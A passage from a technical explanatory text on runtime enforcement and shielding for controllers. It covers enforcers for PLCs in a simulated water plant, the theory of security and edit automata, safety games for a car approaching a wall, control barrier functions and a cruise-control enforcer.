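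Lanotte and colleagues simulated the tanks on a laptop, ran the three control programs on small Raspberry Pi computers, and gave each controller its own enforcer. They then replaced the control programs with five corrupted versions that could make a tank overflow, wear out the valve by switching it rapidly, or run pump 3 dry. One of the original rules was too weak, but the enforcers eventually prevented all of these failures.

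To prevent overflows, the first rule required controller 1 to keep both filling pumps off for a set time when the level in tank 1 was high. A corrupted controller 1 followed this rule but never closed the valve, and tank 2 overflowed. The enforcer had worked correctly, since its rule didn't cover the valve. Lanotte and colleagues then added a rule that controller 1 must close the valve in the same scan cycle as any request to close it. With this rule, the enforcer sent the missing "close" commands and tank 2 stopped overflowing.

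The new rule only helps if controller 2 sends the requests. In another test, a corrupted controller 2 used a false water level and never requested that the valve close, so tank 2 overflowed again. A rule requiring controller 2 to request closure whenever tank 2 is high prevented this. Controller 2's enforcer could apply the rule because it received the true level directly from the sensor. Preventing overflow in tank 2 therefore depended on rules at two controllers, neither of which mentions overflow. The tests covered only five corrupted programs on a simulated plant, which is quite limited evidence that no other rule is missing.

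### Soundness and transparency

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker require an enforcer to be both sound and transparent. An enforcer is sound if its output always satisfies the rule. It is transparent if it preserves any execution that already satisfies the rule, either exactly or up to an agreed notion of equivalence. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A device that always sends "pump off" is sound for the pump rule, and a plain wire is transparent for every rule because it passes all commands unchanged.

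Lanotte and colleagues proved that their enforcers are sound and transparent, whatever program the controller runs. The overflow in tank 2 doesn't contradict the proof, because soundness guarantees that the rule is followed as written, not that the tank won't overflow.

Transparency in this sense doesn't constrain the enforcer after the controller's first mistake, so an enforcer could pass every command until then and ignore the controller afterwards. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, use a stronger requirement that excludes this. The enforcer must pass the controller's next command unchanged whenever the enforcer's output so far, followed by that command, satisfies the rule, so a controller that makes one mistake keeps control of the machine.

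### Enforcers that can only halt

The theory of enforcement began with much simpler mechanisms, which watch a program's steps and terminate it just before it breaks a rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes them with security automata, state machines that read one step at a time and have transitions only for permitted steps. If the automaton has no transition for the next step, the mechanism terminates the program. For the pump rule, the automaton could have one normal state and a countdown of w states, with no transition for "pump on" during the countdown.

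Schneider showed that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. In this setting a trace may be finite, because the program can stop at any time. If a rule isn't a safety property, a trace may violate it at one point but satisfy it after more steps. If the mechanism lets the program reach that point, the program may stop there and leave the rule violated, so the mechanism isn't sound. If it terminates the program earlier, it may cut off an execution that would have satisfied the rule, so it isn't transparent.

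Ligatti and colleagues gave an exact version of the result for enforcers that must leave legal executions unchanged. Such an enforcer can enforce a safety property by halting the program if an algorithm can decide which finite records are legal and the empty record is legal. The empty record must be legal because the enforcer may need to halt the program before its first action.

Halting a controller doesn't stop the plant, so halting is a safe response only if the plant stays safe without commands. Schneider saw no obstacle to using security automata in safety-critical systems, which seems too optimistic for actuators. In the water plant, the two pumps fill tank 1 faster than the valve can empty it. If an enforcer halts controller 1 while both pumps are on, tank 1 overflows unless the pumps switch off when commands stop arriving. But for a pump that cools a reactor, switching off is dangerous.

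### Suppressing, inserting and withholding

Ligatti and colleagues also studied enforcers that let the program continue. A suppression automaton can drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add them, and an edit automaton can do both. Lanotte and colleagues note that C², an earlier device for PLCs by McLaughlin, can suppress commands but can't send its own. In the water plant, such a device could stop pump 3 from starting when its tank is low, but it couldn't close the valve for a controller that ignores requests.

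Edit automata can even enforce some rules that aren't safety properties, by withholding actions. The enforcer suppresses each action but remembers it, so that the program carries on as though the action had happened. Once the record, including the withheld actions, satisfies the rule, the enforcer inserts them all in their original order. This works for infinite renewal properties, which meet the following condition:

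an infinite trace satisfies the rule if and only if infinitely many of its finite prefixes satisfy it.

If the trace satisfies the rule, another legal prefix always follows, so the enforcer eventually releases every action. If the trace violates the rule, it has a last legal prefix, and the enforcer withholds every action after it. The enforcer's output is legal in both cases.

Renewal properties include every safety property and some other rules. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a user may request credentials any number of times and then log in, and may repeat this indefinitely, but must never log in as the administrator. This isn't a safety property, because a record containing only requests for credentials is illegal but becomes legal after a permitted login. It isn't a liveness property either, because logging in as the administrator breaks the rule permanently.

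The rule "everything that is opened is eventually closed" is a renewal property if there is only one thing to open. With two valves it is not, because each can be opened before the other is closed, so that at least one is always open after the first opening. Every opening is still eventually followed by a closing, so the infinite trace is legal, but the enforcer never reaches a point where it can release the commands.

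### Withholding a physical command

Withholding commands works badly on a real machine, even with a single valve. Suppose the rule is that every opening of a drain valve is eventually followed by a closing. When the controller sends "open", the enforcer holds it back until "close" arrives. But the controller may be waiting for the level sensor to show that the tank has drained before it sends "close". The tank can't drain while the valve is shut, so "close" never arrives. If the controller works on a timer instead, the enforcer sends both commands in quick succession, and hardly any water drains. Both cases satisfy the rule, because the valve never receives an "open" that isn't followed by a "close".

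Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their example, an enforcer can't pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide whether to send it. They also exclude actions whose effects may change if they are delayed, which include most commands to motors, valves and brakes.

An actuator is always in some state, so an enforcer that suppresses a command effectively replaces it with the previous command or a default, and that replacement must also satisfy the rules. For example, if an enforcer withholds a brake command for two seconds, the brake stays released and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres.

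### Events that an enforcer can only observe

Schneider noticed that some safety properties can't be enforced by halting the program. One is the rule that a program must not be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. The enforcer can halt the program, but time continues to pass and the limit is exceeded anyway. If the limit counts the program's execution steps instead of seconds, halting works because a halted program takes no more steps.

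*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) built this distinction into the theory by separating controllable actions, which an enforcer can prevent, from actions it can only observe, such as clock ticks. Roughly, halting can enforce a rule if every violation has a bad prefix that ends in a controllable action. Deciding whether a rule meets this condition is PSPACE-complete for rules given as regular languages and undecidable for context-free languages, a larger class that includes rules about arbitrarily deep nesting.

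Two rules from Basin and colleagues have counterparts in the water plant. The first, that no login may occur for three time units after a failure, resembles "pump 3 doesn't start for three ticks after a low reading". Halting can enforce both of these because the bad prefix ends in a login or a start command. The second, that a delivery must follow each request within three time units, resembles "the valve closes within three ticks of a request". Here the bad prefix ends in a clock tick, which halting can't prevent, so it can't enforce either rule. Until that tick, the valve could still have closed in time.

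An enforcer that can insert a "close" command can meet the deadline by sending the command before time runs out, as the one at controller 1 did. What is enforceable therefore depends on what the enforcer can do with each action. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, distinguish four kinds of action, illustrated here with examples from machines:

| Kind of action | Can the enforcer insert it? | Can the enforcer suppress it? | Example |
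|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | A valve command that reaches the valve only through the enforcer |
| Insertable | Yes | No | Braking, in a car whose pedal also acts directly on the brakes |
| Suppressible | No | Yes | Running a motor, if the enforcer has only a cut-off switch |
| Observable | No | No | A change in water level, or a clock tick |

Khoury and Hallé proved that giving an enforcer more control over an action never reduces the set of rules it can enforce. An enforcer that can only observe actions can enforce only rules that nothing can violate. They also showed that to enforce a rule by withholding actions, the enforcer must be able to both suppress the latest action and insert it later whenever the record so far is illegal. If the drain valve's trace includes clock ticks, this condition fails as soon as a tick passes between "open" and "close", because the enforcer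 can't hold back the tick. Infinite renewal properties are therefore an upper limit on what an enforcer might enforce, and when the actuator is on a clock, it can usually enforce far fewer rules.

Sensor readings impose a similar limit. An enforcer can change the reading it forwards to the controller, but not the actual water level. It also depends on accurate readings. Lanotte and colleagues exclude sensor tampering from their study and warn that measurement noise could cause an enforcer to make harmful corrections. For example, one false low reading would keep pump 3 off for w cycles.

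### A legal command at every tick

Many machines need a command at every tick, so an enforcer cannot halt the controller or delay its commands. Pinisetty and colleagues studied this case for synchronous programs, which read their inputs and compute their outputs within a single tick. Their enforcer edits the inputs if necessary, runs the program on them, and then edits the outputs if necessary.

In the worked example, A and B are inputs and R is an output. The rule is that B never occurs together with either A or R.

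| Inputs | Legal outputs |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | R or no R |
| A only | R or no R |
| B only | No R |
| A and B | None |

Suppose A and B arrive together. The enforcer has to remove at least one of them, and it may pass on only B. If the program then responds with R, the enforcer removes R as well. Every set of inputs the enforcer can pass on has a legal output, so the enforcer never gets stuck.

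Pinisetty and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a safety rule is enforceable exactly when every non-violating state of its automaton has at least one combination of inputs and outputs that avoids a violation. They tested enforcers on nine programs, including a pacemaker model, and found that mean execution time rose by 12% to 39%.

Their condition relies on the enforcer being free to edit inputs, but editing a sensor reading doesn't change what the sensor measured. Suppose A and B are switches at opposite ends of a sliding gate's track, and both have closed because something is jammed. The enforcer can edit the program's input to show only A closed, but both switches remain closed. If the rule is about the switches themselves, it has already been violated, and no output can change that. A rule on real events therefore needs a stronger condition. For every reading the plant might produce,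 there must be a legal command that leaves this condition true afterwards. Working out when it holds means solving a game against the environment, as with a vehicle approaching a wall.

### Dead ends

Some rules allow a step that puts a machine in a doomed state, where no next step is legal. Suppose a machine's fan must run at the tick after its heater runs, but a technician has locked the fan off for maintenance, so another rule forbids it from ever running. Turning on the heater breaks neither rule at that tick, but at the next tick the fan has to be both on and off.

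Pinisetty and colleagues repair such rules by treating every step into a dead end as a violation. This may create new dead ends, so their algorithm repeats this until none remain. Here the repaired rule forbids turning on the heater, and an enforcer can uphold it. If the starting state turns out to be a dead end, no enforcer exists. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, which uses infinite traces, a record that leads to a dead end already counts as a bad prefix. The repair lets the enforcer detect these bad prefixes one step earlier, while it can still avoid them.

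### Why separate enforcers may not combine

Suppose the heater and fan rules have separate enforcers, connected in series. Both enforcers pass the command to turn on the heater, as transparency requires, because it violates neither rule. At the next tick, one enforcer turns the fan on and the other turns it off. The last enforcer in the series determines the command, so the other's rule is broken. A single enforcer built for both rules would have kept the heater off.

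The water plant has a similar conflict. To limit wear on the valve, Lanotte and colleagues used a rule that forbids it from both opening and closing within the same window of 10,000 scan cycles, or ten seconds. To prevent overflows, another rule requires the valve to close in the same cycle as any request to close it. They tested these rules separately. If both applied to controller 1 and a request to close arrived just after the valve had opened, one rule would require closing it immediately and the other would forbid closing it until the window ended. An engineer would have to decide whether to risk wearing out the valve or overflowing the tank.

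Schneider observed that several halting enforcers together enforce all their rules, because any one of them can stop the program. Lanotte and colleagues report a result by Pinisetty and Tripakis that separate enforcers that may delay events can be combined if the rules are all safety properties or all guarantee properties. They can't be combined for regular rules in general, whether the enforcers work in series or in parallel.

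Enforcers that withhold commands can break each other's rules when they run in sequence. For example, one rule for a dosing pump requires complete pairs of doses, and another requires complete batches of three. The controller sends four dose commands and stops. The enforcer for pairs releases all four, then the enforcer for batches releases three and withholds the last. Three doses don't make complete pairs, so the output breaks the first rule. If the enforcers swap places, the output is two doses, which isn't a complete batch. A single enforcer for both rules would wait for six commands before releasing any.

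Lanotte and colleagues avoid such problems by building one enforcer for all the rules on a controller. Its states combine the states of the machines for the individual rules, so it can grow quickly. Their bound on the work needed to build it is proportional to

|𝒫| · m^(k+1),

where |𝒫| is the number of possible actions, m is the size of the combined rule, and k is the number of times "and" joins two parts of it. Rules on different controllers don't have to be merged in this way. Soundness and transparency continue to hold for each controller when it runs in a network with others, as long as each rule concerns only the actions of its own controller.

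## A vehicle approaching a wall

A checker for a vehicle approaching a wall has to remember some earlier positions so it can compare them with the newest one and enforce limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). To keep the vehicle from hitting the wall, it also has to predict, before allowing a command, whether the vehicle could still stop in time afterward. This prediction is much harder than enforcing the limits, and it requires a model of the vehicle.

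### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

Take a car on a straight road whose checker receives its position once per tick. Let s(t) be the position at tick t and Δ the length of a tick. Speed is then the change in position divided by Δ, acceleration is the change in speed divided by Δ, and jerk is the change in acceleration divided by Δ:

- speed: [s(t) − s(t−1)] / Δ
- acceleration: [s(t) − 2s(t−1) + s(t−2)] / Δ²
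- jerk: [s(t) − 3s(t−1) + 3s(t−2) − s(t−3)] / Δ³

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, give the general formula for the difference of order k:

D_k(t) = (1/Δ^k) · Σ (−1)^i · C(k, i) · s(t − i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from k. With one-second ticks and positions of 0, 6, 12 and 15 metres, the latest speed is 3 m/s, the latest acceleration is −3 m/s² and the jerk is −3 m/s³.

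A differential safety property is a rule that limits such differences, and its order is the highest k that appears in it. A rule of order k depends only on the last k + 1 positions, because no others appear in its formula. If the road has finitely many positions, every test on a window of k + 1 consecutive positions is also a rule of order k. This is because the newest position and the differences up to order k determine the earlier positions in the window, so a rule can pick out any set of windows by their differences. For example, a rule can require a car to brake harder the closer it is to an obstacle.

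A rule of order k doesn't apply until the record contains k + 1 positions, so a combined limit on position, speed and acceleration checks nothing in the first two ticks of a run, not even position. Cano and colleagues therefore also give a version that applies each limit as soon as there are enough positions to evaluate it.

An enforcer needs to store only k positions, because the last position in the window is the one the command leads to. For an acceleration limit, it stores the current position and the previous one, works out every position the car might reach next, and tests each resulting window of three. Cano and colleagues proved that k stored positions are always enough, and that for every k of at least 2, some rule requires all k.

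Their proof uses a small game. For k = 3, the environment starts the car at position 0 or 1. The car then passes through a corridor, positions 2 and 3, whatever the controller does. The controller then sends it to position 4 or 5. A car that started at 0 must go to 4, and a car that started at 1 must go to 5. Checking this rule takes four consecutive positions, such as 1, 2, 3, 5, so it is a rule of order 3.

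At the end of the corridor, an enforcer that stores the last three positions has either 0, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 3, so it can permit the right commands for each starting position. An enforcer that stores only the last two has 2, 3 in both cases, so it must permit the same commands in both. It has to permit something, and any choice is wrong for one of the two starting positions. The same argument works for larger k with a corridor of k − 1 positions.

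The result is about remembering raw positions rather than memory in general. An enforcer that can choose what to store needs only one bit in this game, since it can record the starting position and keep that bit until the corridor ends. Better sensors also help, since an enforcer with a speedometer can apply a speed limit without remembering any positions.

### Legal but doomed

In the model that Cano and colleagues use, a command is the distance to move in the next tick. The car can always stop by moving zero, so it can always obey a rule that limits only its position. If a second rule limits acceleration, a fast car needs several ticks to slow down, and close to the wall it may have to break one of the two rules. On a real road, the brakes and tyres impose the acceleration limit, so a car in that situation can't exceed it and hits the wall.

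A safety game makes this precise. It has a finite set of states, some of which are bad, and a set of commands. In each state the controller picks a command, and the environment then picks the next state from those the command may lead to. The controller wins if the game never reaches a bad state. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer, 2014) describes such games as a natural model of a controller that must avoid failures however its environment behaves. Treating the environment as an opponent, even though it has no intentions, ensures that a guarantee covers every outcome in the model.

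The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can win. A simple algorithm finds it by marking all the other states, much as Pinisetty and colleagues removed dead ends, but allowing for everything the environment may do:

1. Mark every bad state.
2. Mark every state in which each available command might lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round marks nothing new.

Suppose a car heading for a wall can have a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per tick. At each tick the controller can raise or lower the speed by one or leave it unchanged, and the car then moves forward at the new speed. If the car moves, the environment may push it one cell further, perhaps because the road slopes. The car crashes if its distance to the wall falls to zero or below.

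| Speed | Distances marked in round 1 | Distances marked in round 2 | Winning region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 1 cell or more |
| 1 | None | None | 1 cell or more |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | None | 3 cells or more |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 6 cells or more |

At speed 3 and five cells from the wall, the best command is to brake to speed 2. The car then moves two or three cells. If it moves three, it is two cells from the wall at speed 2. Round 1 has already marked that state, so round 2 marks the five-cell state too. At speed 3 and six cells from the wall, braking leaves the car three or four cells away at speed 2, which is far enough. A third round marks nothing, and the algorithm stops.

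Every unmarked state has a command whose outcomes are all unmarked, so the controller can stay in unmarked states forever by choosing such a command at every tick. The environment can force a crash within i ticks from any state marked in round i. A controller in a marked (doomed) state can't guarantee that it will avoid a crash, but it may still avoid one. For example, a car two cells from the wall at speed 2 can brake and stop one cell short if the environment doesn't push.

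*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) gives a version of the marking whose worst-case running time is proportional to the number of state-command pairs times the largest number of outcomes a command can have. Schmalz and Jain still found it unusable in practice because there were too many unsafe states to propagate. If only one state needs to be checked, an alternative is to start from an existing policy and try to prove that it avoids failures, changing it only where the search finds an unsafe state. This method also has a polynomial worst case, and it may look at only a small part of the game. An earlier depth-first search was also fast on most benchmarks, but Schmalz and Jain constructed games on which its running time grows exponentially.

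Storing the answer can be as hard as computing it, because a table with one entry per state may be far too large for an embedded controller. For the car, a checker can store just one minimum distance per speed (1, 1, 3 and 6), because a car that is safe at some distance and speed is also safe further away or at a lower speed. Geeraerts and colleagues generalized this idea, using an ordering on the states so that a program can store commands for only a few of them.

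### Shields

An enforcer built from the winning region is called a shield. It blocks a command if any of its possible outcomes lies outside the region, and passes it otherwise. At speed 3 and ten cells from the wall, keeping the same speed brings the car to seven or six cells, so the shield passes the command. At nine cells, the same command might bring the car to five, which is outside the region at that speed, so the shield requires braking even though the car can't hit the wall during that tick.

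No enforcer that guarantees safety can interfere less than the shield. The shield blocks a command only when it could lead to a bad state or a doomed one, from which the environment can force a crash whatever the enforcer does next. Any enforcer that guarantees safety must therefore block the same command. This assumes that the vehicle starts in the winning region and that the model includes exactly the outcomes that can happen. The guarantee fails if the model omits pushes that do happen, while including pushes that never happen makes the shield brake earlier than it needs to.

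The argument settles which commands to block but not what to send instead. When the vehicle is seven cells from the wall at speed 2, the shield has to block speeding up, but it may either keep the speed or brake. Cano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shield. The first gives the controller a list of permitted commands before it chooses, and the second corrects its choice afterwards. Both use the same winning region. With the first kind, the controller makes the choice itself, which seems preferable if it was designed to take such a list.

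*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea for hardware designs too complex to verify. Like the enforcers for synchronous programs, the shield has to correct an output within the same time step. The paper shows that the choice of replacement output can affect later steps. In its example, a controller runs the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two lights must never both be green, and both must be red for at least one step before green switches from one road to the other.

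If the farm road has a green light and a faulty controller turns both lights green, the shield can either keep only the farm road green or turn both lights red. The highway can legally turn green next only if the shield turned both lights red. Because the shield has no way to determine which output the controller should have produced, it tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. Bloem and colleagues also limit how many steps in a row the shield may deviate from the controller after a violation. If a second violation occurs during that period, the shield switches to a mode that still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its changes small.

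### Stopping from 20 metres per second

Real distances show how much the prediction matters. A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall, can brake at 5 m/s², and needs 0.1 seconds between the checker's decision and the start of braking. It covers

20 × 0.1 = 2 m

before the brakes act, and then

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

while braking. It therefore needs 42 metres and 4.1 seconds to stop. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses the same example without the delay: a robot is safe only if its distance to the wall is at least v² / (2b), where v is its speed towards the wall and b its maximum braking. Roboticists call the states that break this condition without yet touching the wall inevitable collision states.

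Now compare a checker that predicts the car's position two seconds ahead at constant speed, and brakes if the predicted position reaches the wall. At 20 m/s it reacts at 40 metres. The car travels 2 metres before the brakes act and has 38 metres left, so it hits the wall at

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 38) = √20 ≈ 4.5 m/s.

A more accurate prediction over the same two seconds gives a worse result. Suppose the checker instead predicts the car's motion under full braking, and intervenes only when this predicted path reaches the wall within two seconds. The car covers 31 metres in that time, so the checker does not intervene until the wall is 31 metres away, and the car hits it at about 10.5 m/s. The prediction is correct for the full two seconds, but the car is still moving when they end, and the checker does not compute what happens after that.

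The constant-speed checker can be correct if its horizon depends on speed. The horizon must be 0.1 + v / (2b) seconds, which is 2.1 seconds at 20 m/s and 3.1 seconds at 30 m/s. A fixed two-second horizon is enough up to 19 m/s, but at 10 m/s it makes the checker brake 20 metres from the wall when the car needs only 11 to stop.

All these figures depend on how hard the car can brake. If the checker intervenes at 42 metres but the road is wet and the car brakes at only 4 m/s², the car hits the wall at about 8.9 m/s. A checker that decides only once every 0.1 seconds must also allow for the distance the car may cover before the next decision, which is another 2 metres at this speed.

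### When a finite lookahead is enough

In a finite game, a long enough lookahead is always exact. Every round of the marking algorithm except the last marks at least one new state, so the algorithm stops within as many rounds as there are states. If the environment can force a crash, it can do so within that many ticks, so a checker that looks this far ahead finds every state from which a crash can be forced. The bound is often larger than necessary. In the game with four speeds, only two rounds marked new states, however long the road was.

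Real positions and speeds are continuous, so a game about them has infinitely many states, and the marking may never finish, as *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) points out. For a car on a straight line, algebra gives the answer directly. For more complicated motion, a checker can use a plan that ends in a state where the vehicle can remain safely forever. A car stopped short of a wall is in such a state as long as nothing else will hit it, which other traffic makes uncertain.

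*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes how this works at runtime. The vehicle starts with a verified plan for reaching a safe state. At each step, the planner searches for a new trajectory that begins with the intended motion and ends with another manoeuvre to a safe state. If the planner can verify such a trajectory, the vehicle follows the first part of it; otherwise, the vehicle carries out the already verified manoeuvre from the previous step. By induction, the vehicle always has a safe plan, although no single plan covers more than the time needed to reach a safe state.

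That time depends on the fallback. Full braking from 20 m/s takes 4.1 seconds, including the delay. Braking at a more comfortable 2 m/s² takes 10.1 seconds and 102 metres, so a checker that plans only gentle stops has to predict further ahead and intervene much earlier.

Model predictive control uses the same principle. The controller repeatedly optimises a plan over a fixed horizon and carries out only the first command. Derajić explains that a longer horizon alone can't establish safety for all later times. Designers therefore require each plan to end in a terminal set, where every state has a command that keeps the vehicle inside the set and free of collisions. After one step, the rest of the old plan followed by one such command is a valid new plan, so a solution always exists if the prediction was right and the constraints haven't changed. For highway driving, *Unifying Decision Making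 and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) uses a terminal set from which maximum braking stops the car without a collision.

This approach takes much less computation but blocks some safe commands. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, notes that infinite-horizon safe sets usually take too long to compute in real time, whereas finding one valid trajectory to a safe state avoids computing the largest such set. But failing to find a trajectory doesn't show that none exists. A checker whose only fallback is braking in a straight line will brake for an obstacle that the car could still have steered around. When the car faces a wide wall on a straight road, the test is exact because braking is the best the car can do.

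### Aircraft cannot stop

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so standing still is no use as a fallback. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses a circular holding pattern instead. If one lap of the circle is clear of the terrain, so is every later lap, and a finite check covers an infinite future. (This ignores fuel, so "forever" means until someone has to land.)

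An aircraft flying at 100 m/s and banked at 60 degrees in a level turn follows a circle with a radius of about 590 metres. It needs at least that much clear air ahead, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn, and the rest of the circle must also be clear. An aircraft entering a narrow valley may therefore already be unable to avoid a crash while the nearest rock is still far away, whereas a car needs only enough room to stop.

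Wind can make it impossible to use circling as a fallback. *Safe Periodic Trochoidal Paths for Fixed-Wing UAVs in Confined Windy Environments* (2025) proposes a periodic path adapted to the wind instead, because an aircraft circling in wind has to keep changing its roll angle and, depending on the wind and the radius, may be unable to stay on the circle. A checker that stores only still-air circles may therefore approve a plan that ends in a circle the aircraft can't fly.

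Other work starts from a fallback manoeuvre and derives the safe states from it. In *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), a candidate plan follows the intended trajectory up to a switching time, then switches to a backup controller that keeps the aircraft in a safe set from then on. The backup is needed because the intended trajectory may end in a state from which the aircraft can't recover. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies a related method to the VISTA F-16, a flight-test jet, using a 180-degree turn at constant altitude as the backup manoeuvre. Limits on the aircraft's state weren't enough on their own, because an aircraft can be within all of them and still be about to exceed one.

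### Computing a shield for a moving vehicle

Cano and colleagues tested three ways to compute shields for limits of order k. The baseline treats every record of k + 1 positions as one state of a larger game. The direct method stores k positions, as described above. The iterative method starts with position, then adds speed, acceleration and so on. At each level, it discards every record whose most recent positions the previous level showed would inevitably lead to a violation. For example, it does not examine the jerk of a car that is already certain to break its speed limit or hit the wall.

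All three methods give the same permitted commands once enough positions are available, but their costs differ. The direct method takes time proportional to at most

|S|^(k+1) · |A|,

where |S| is the number of positions and |A| the number of commands. The exponent makes high orders expensive. But a vehicle can reach only a few positions in one tick, and if that number is at most B (with the same limit on how many positions lead to any one position), the bound falls to |S| · B^k · |A|.

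The tests used a vehicle on a two-dimensional grid with a wall at one side. Its commands move it some number of cells in each direction, never backwards, and the environment may add or subtract a small disturbance. The programs ran on a MacBook with a limit of 60 seconds. Half of the ten main benchmarks show the range of results:

| Grid and limits | Baseline | Direct | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
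| 40 × 40, up to order 3 | 39.7 s, 2,420 MB | 1.9 s, 220 MB | 1.4 s, 219 MB |
| 20 × 20, up to order 5 | 46.5 s, 4,518 MB | 5.4 s, 607 MB | 6.5 s, 614 MB |
| 470 × 120, up to order 4 | Timeout | 48.1 s, 2,465 MB | 19.1 s, 956 MB |
| 540 × 120, up to order 4 | Timeout | Timeout | 24.3 s, 883 MB |
| 540 × 120, up to order 4, higher speeds and looser limits | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |

Over all ten, the baseline timed out four times, the direct method twice and the iterative method once. The iterative method helps most when the lower levels discard many records. On the 470 × 120 grid it discarded about 90% of the records before each of the last two levels. On the 20 × 20 grid in the table it discarded nothing until the fifth level and was slightly slower than the direct method.

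In simulated runs towards the wall, a shield that enforced only the speed limit allowed an average of 2.5 violations per run when speed and acceleration violations were both counted. A shield that enforced the limits of all four orders allowed no violations. The theory guarantees this result, so it mostly confirms that the program works as intended. More surprisingly, when violations of all four limits were counted, the shield for speed and acceleration allowed 8.25 per run, compared with 5.45 for the shield for speed alone. This may be because vehicles with the speed-only shield went faster and finished sooner, so they had fewer ticks in which to break a limit.

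These tests provide little information about a real car. Its engine and brakes produce forces, not displacements that the controller can pick from a list, and it keeps moving between ticks. A finite difference measures average speed over a tick, so it can miss a short burst of speed or a jolt lasting a twentieth of a second. The position test can also miss what happens between ticks, because the model checks only where the vehicle is at each tick. A vehicle that moves ten cells per tick could in principle pass through an obstacle nine cells wide. Cano and colleagues leave the effect of such shields on continuous motion to future work.

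### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often handle continuous motion with a control barrier function, a function h of the vehicle's state that is zero or positive in the states to be kept and negative in all the forbidden ones. In its simplest form, the enforcer allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero and may not fall at all, so the vehicle never crosses it. If the controller's command breaks the condition, the enforcer solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest command that satisfies it.

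For the car, a suitable choice is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, h = d − v² / (2b), leaving out the reaction time. If the car brakes at a rate a, then dh/dt = v(a/b − 1), and the condition becomes

a ≥ b(1 − γh/v).

With v = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, h is 20 at 60 metres from the wall, and the car doesn't have to brake. If it is still going at 20 m/s at 50 metres, it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it has to brake as hard as it can. A shield for the same car would not intervene until the last moment, and would then require full braking. The barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently, and a larger γ makes it behave more like the shield.

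The choice of h matters. If h is only the distance d, then dh/dt = −v, which doesn't include the braking rate, so the condition doesn't limit the command until the car is already going too fast. Derajić describes higher-order barrier functions that deal with this problem. Limits on braking can also leave no command that satisfies the condition. Engineers then often let the enforcer violate the condition at a penalty so that it always returns a command, but the guarantee holds only while the condition is satisfied.

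Finding a good h for a complicated vehicle is the continuous version of finding the winning region. One method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, works backwards from the collision states much as the marking algorithm does, usually on a grid. Its memory use and computing time grow exponentially with the number of state variables, so it is limited to systems with about five or six. Derajić trains neural networks to approximate the result, and one of these methods works for systems with up to 13 state variables. The networks are fast enough to use while a robot is moving, but with a small error near the boundary, they can label a state safe when a collision is already unavoidable.

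## Following another car

A checker for a car approaching a wall needs little more than a model of that car, because the wall doesn't move. If the car is following another car, the checker also needs assumptions about how the car ahead may move. These assumptions determine how closely the checker lets its own car follow, but it can't make the car ahead obey them.

### An enforcer for cruise control

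Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it down behind slower traffic. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) designed an enforcer for a cruise controller that may be faulty. The rule is that the gap to the car in front must stay above 10 metres.

The rule for following another car is written as a hybrid automaton, a state machine that also describes continuous motion. It has five modes, including ones for accelerating, cruising and decelerating. In each mode, differential equations describe how the gap and the speed change, and an invariant is a condition that must remain true while the car is in that mode. Each transition between modes has a command and a guard, the condition under which that command may take effect. Breaking the rule puts the automaton in a trap mode that it cannot leave.

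The controller sends one command per second. At each of these ticks, the enforcer reads the car's speed and acceleration and the gap, and computes how they will change before the next tick. It then acts as follows:

- If the guard for the command holds, the enforcer passes the command.
- If the guard doesn't hold, the enforcer holds the command back and lets the car continue as before. It may send the command later.
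- If the current mode's invariant is about to fail between two ticks, the enforcer sends a command at that moment. This is the held-back command if its guard now holds, and otherwise any other command that the automaton permits.

The last of these goes beyond the synchronous enforcers of Pinisetty and colleagues, which can correct commands only at the ticks themselves.

In the example, the lead car drives at a constant 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The following car starts 95 metres behind it at 10 m/s, and its controller accelerates too much. Without the enforcer, the gap eventually falls below 10 metres. With it, the run goes like this:

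| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Controller sends | Enforcer sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 98.9 | 10.0 | Accelerate | Nothing new |
| 1.29 | Just over 100 | 10.0 | | Accelerate, delayed from 1.00 |
| 3.00 | 104.7 | 12.7 | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| 5.22 | Just under 100 | 19.4 | | Cruise, inserted |
| 6.00 | 95.6 | 19.4 | Cruise | Cruise |
| 9.00 | 79.2 | 19.4 | Accelerate | Nothing new |
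| 10.67 | Just under 70 | 19.4 | | Decelerate, inserted |
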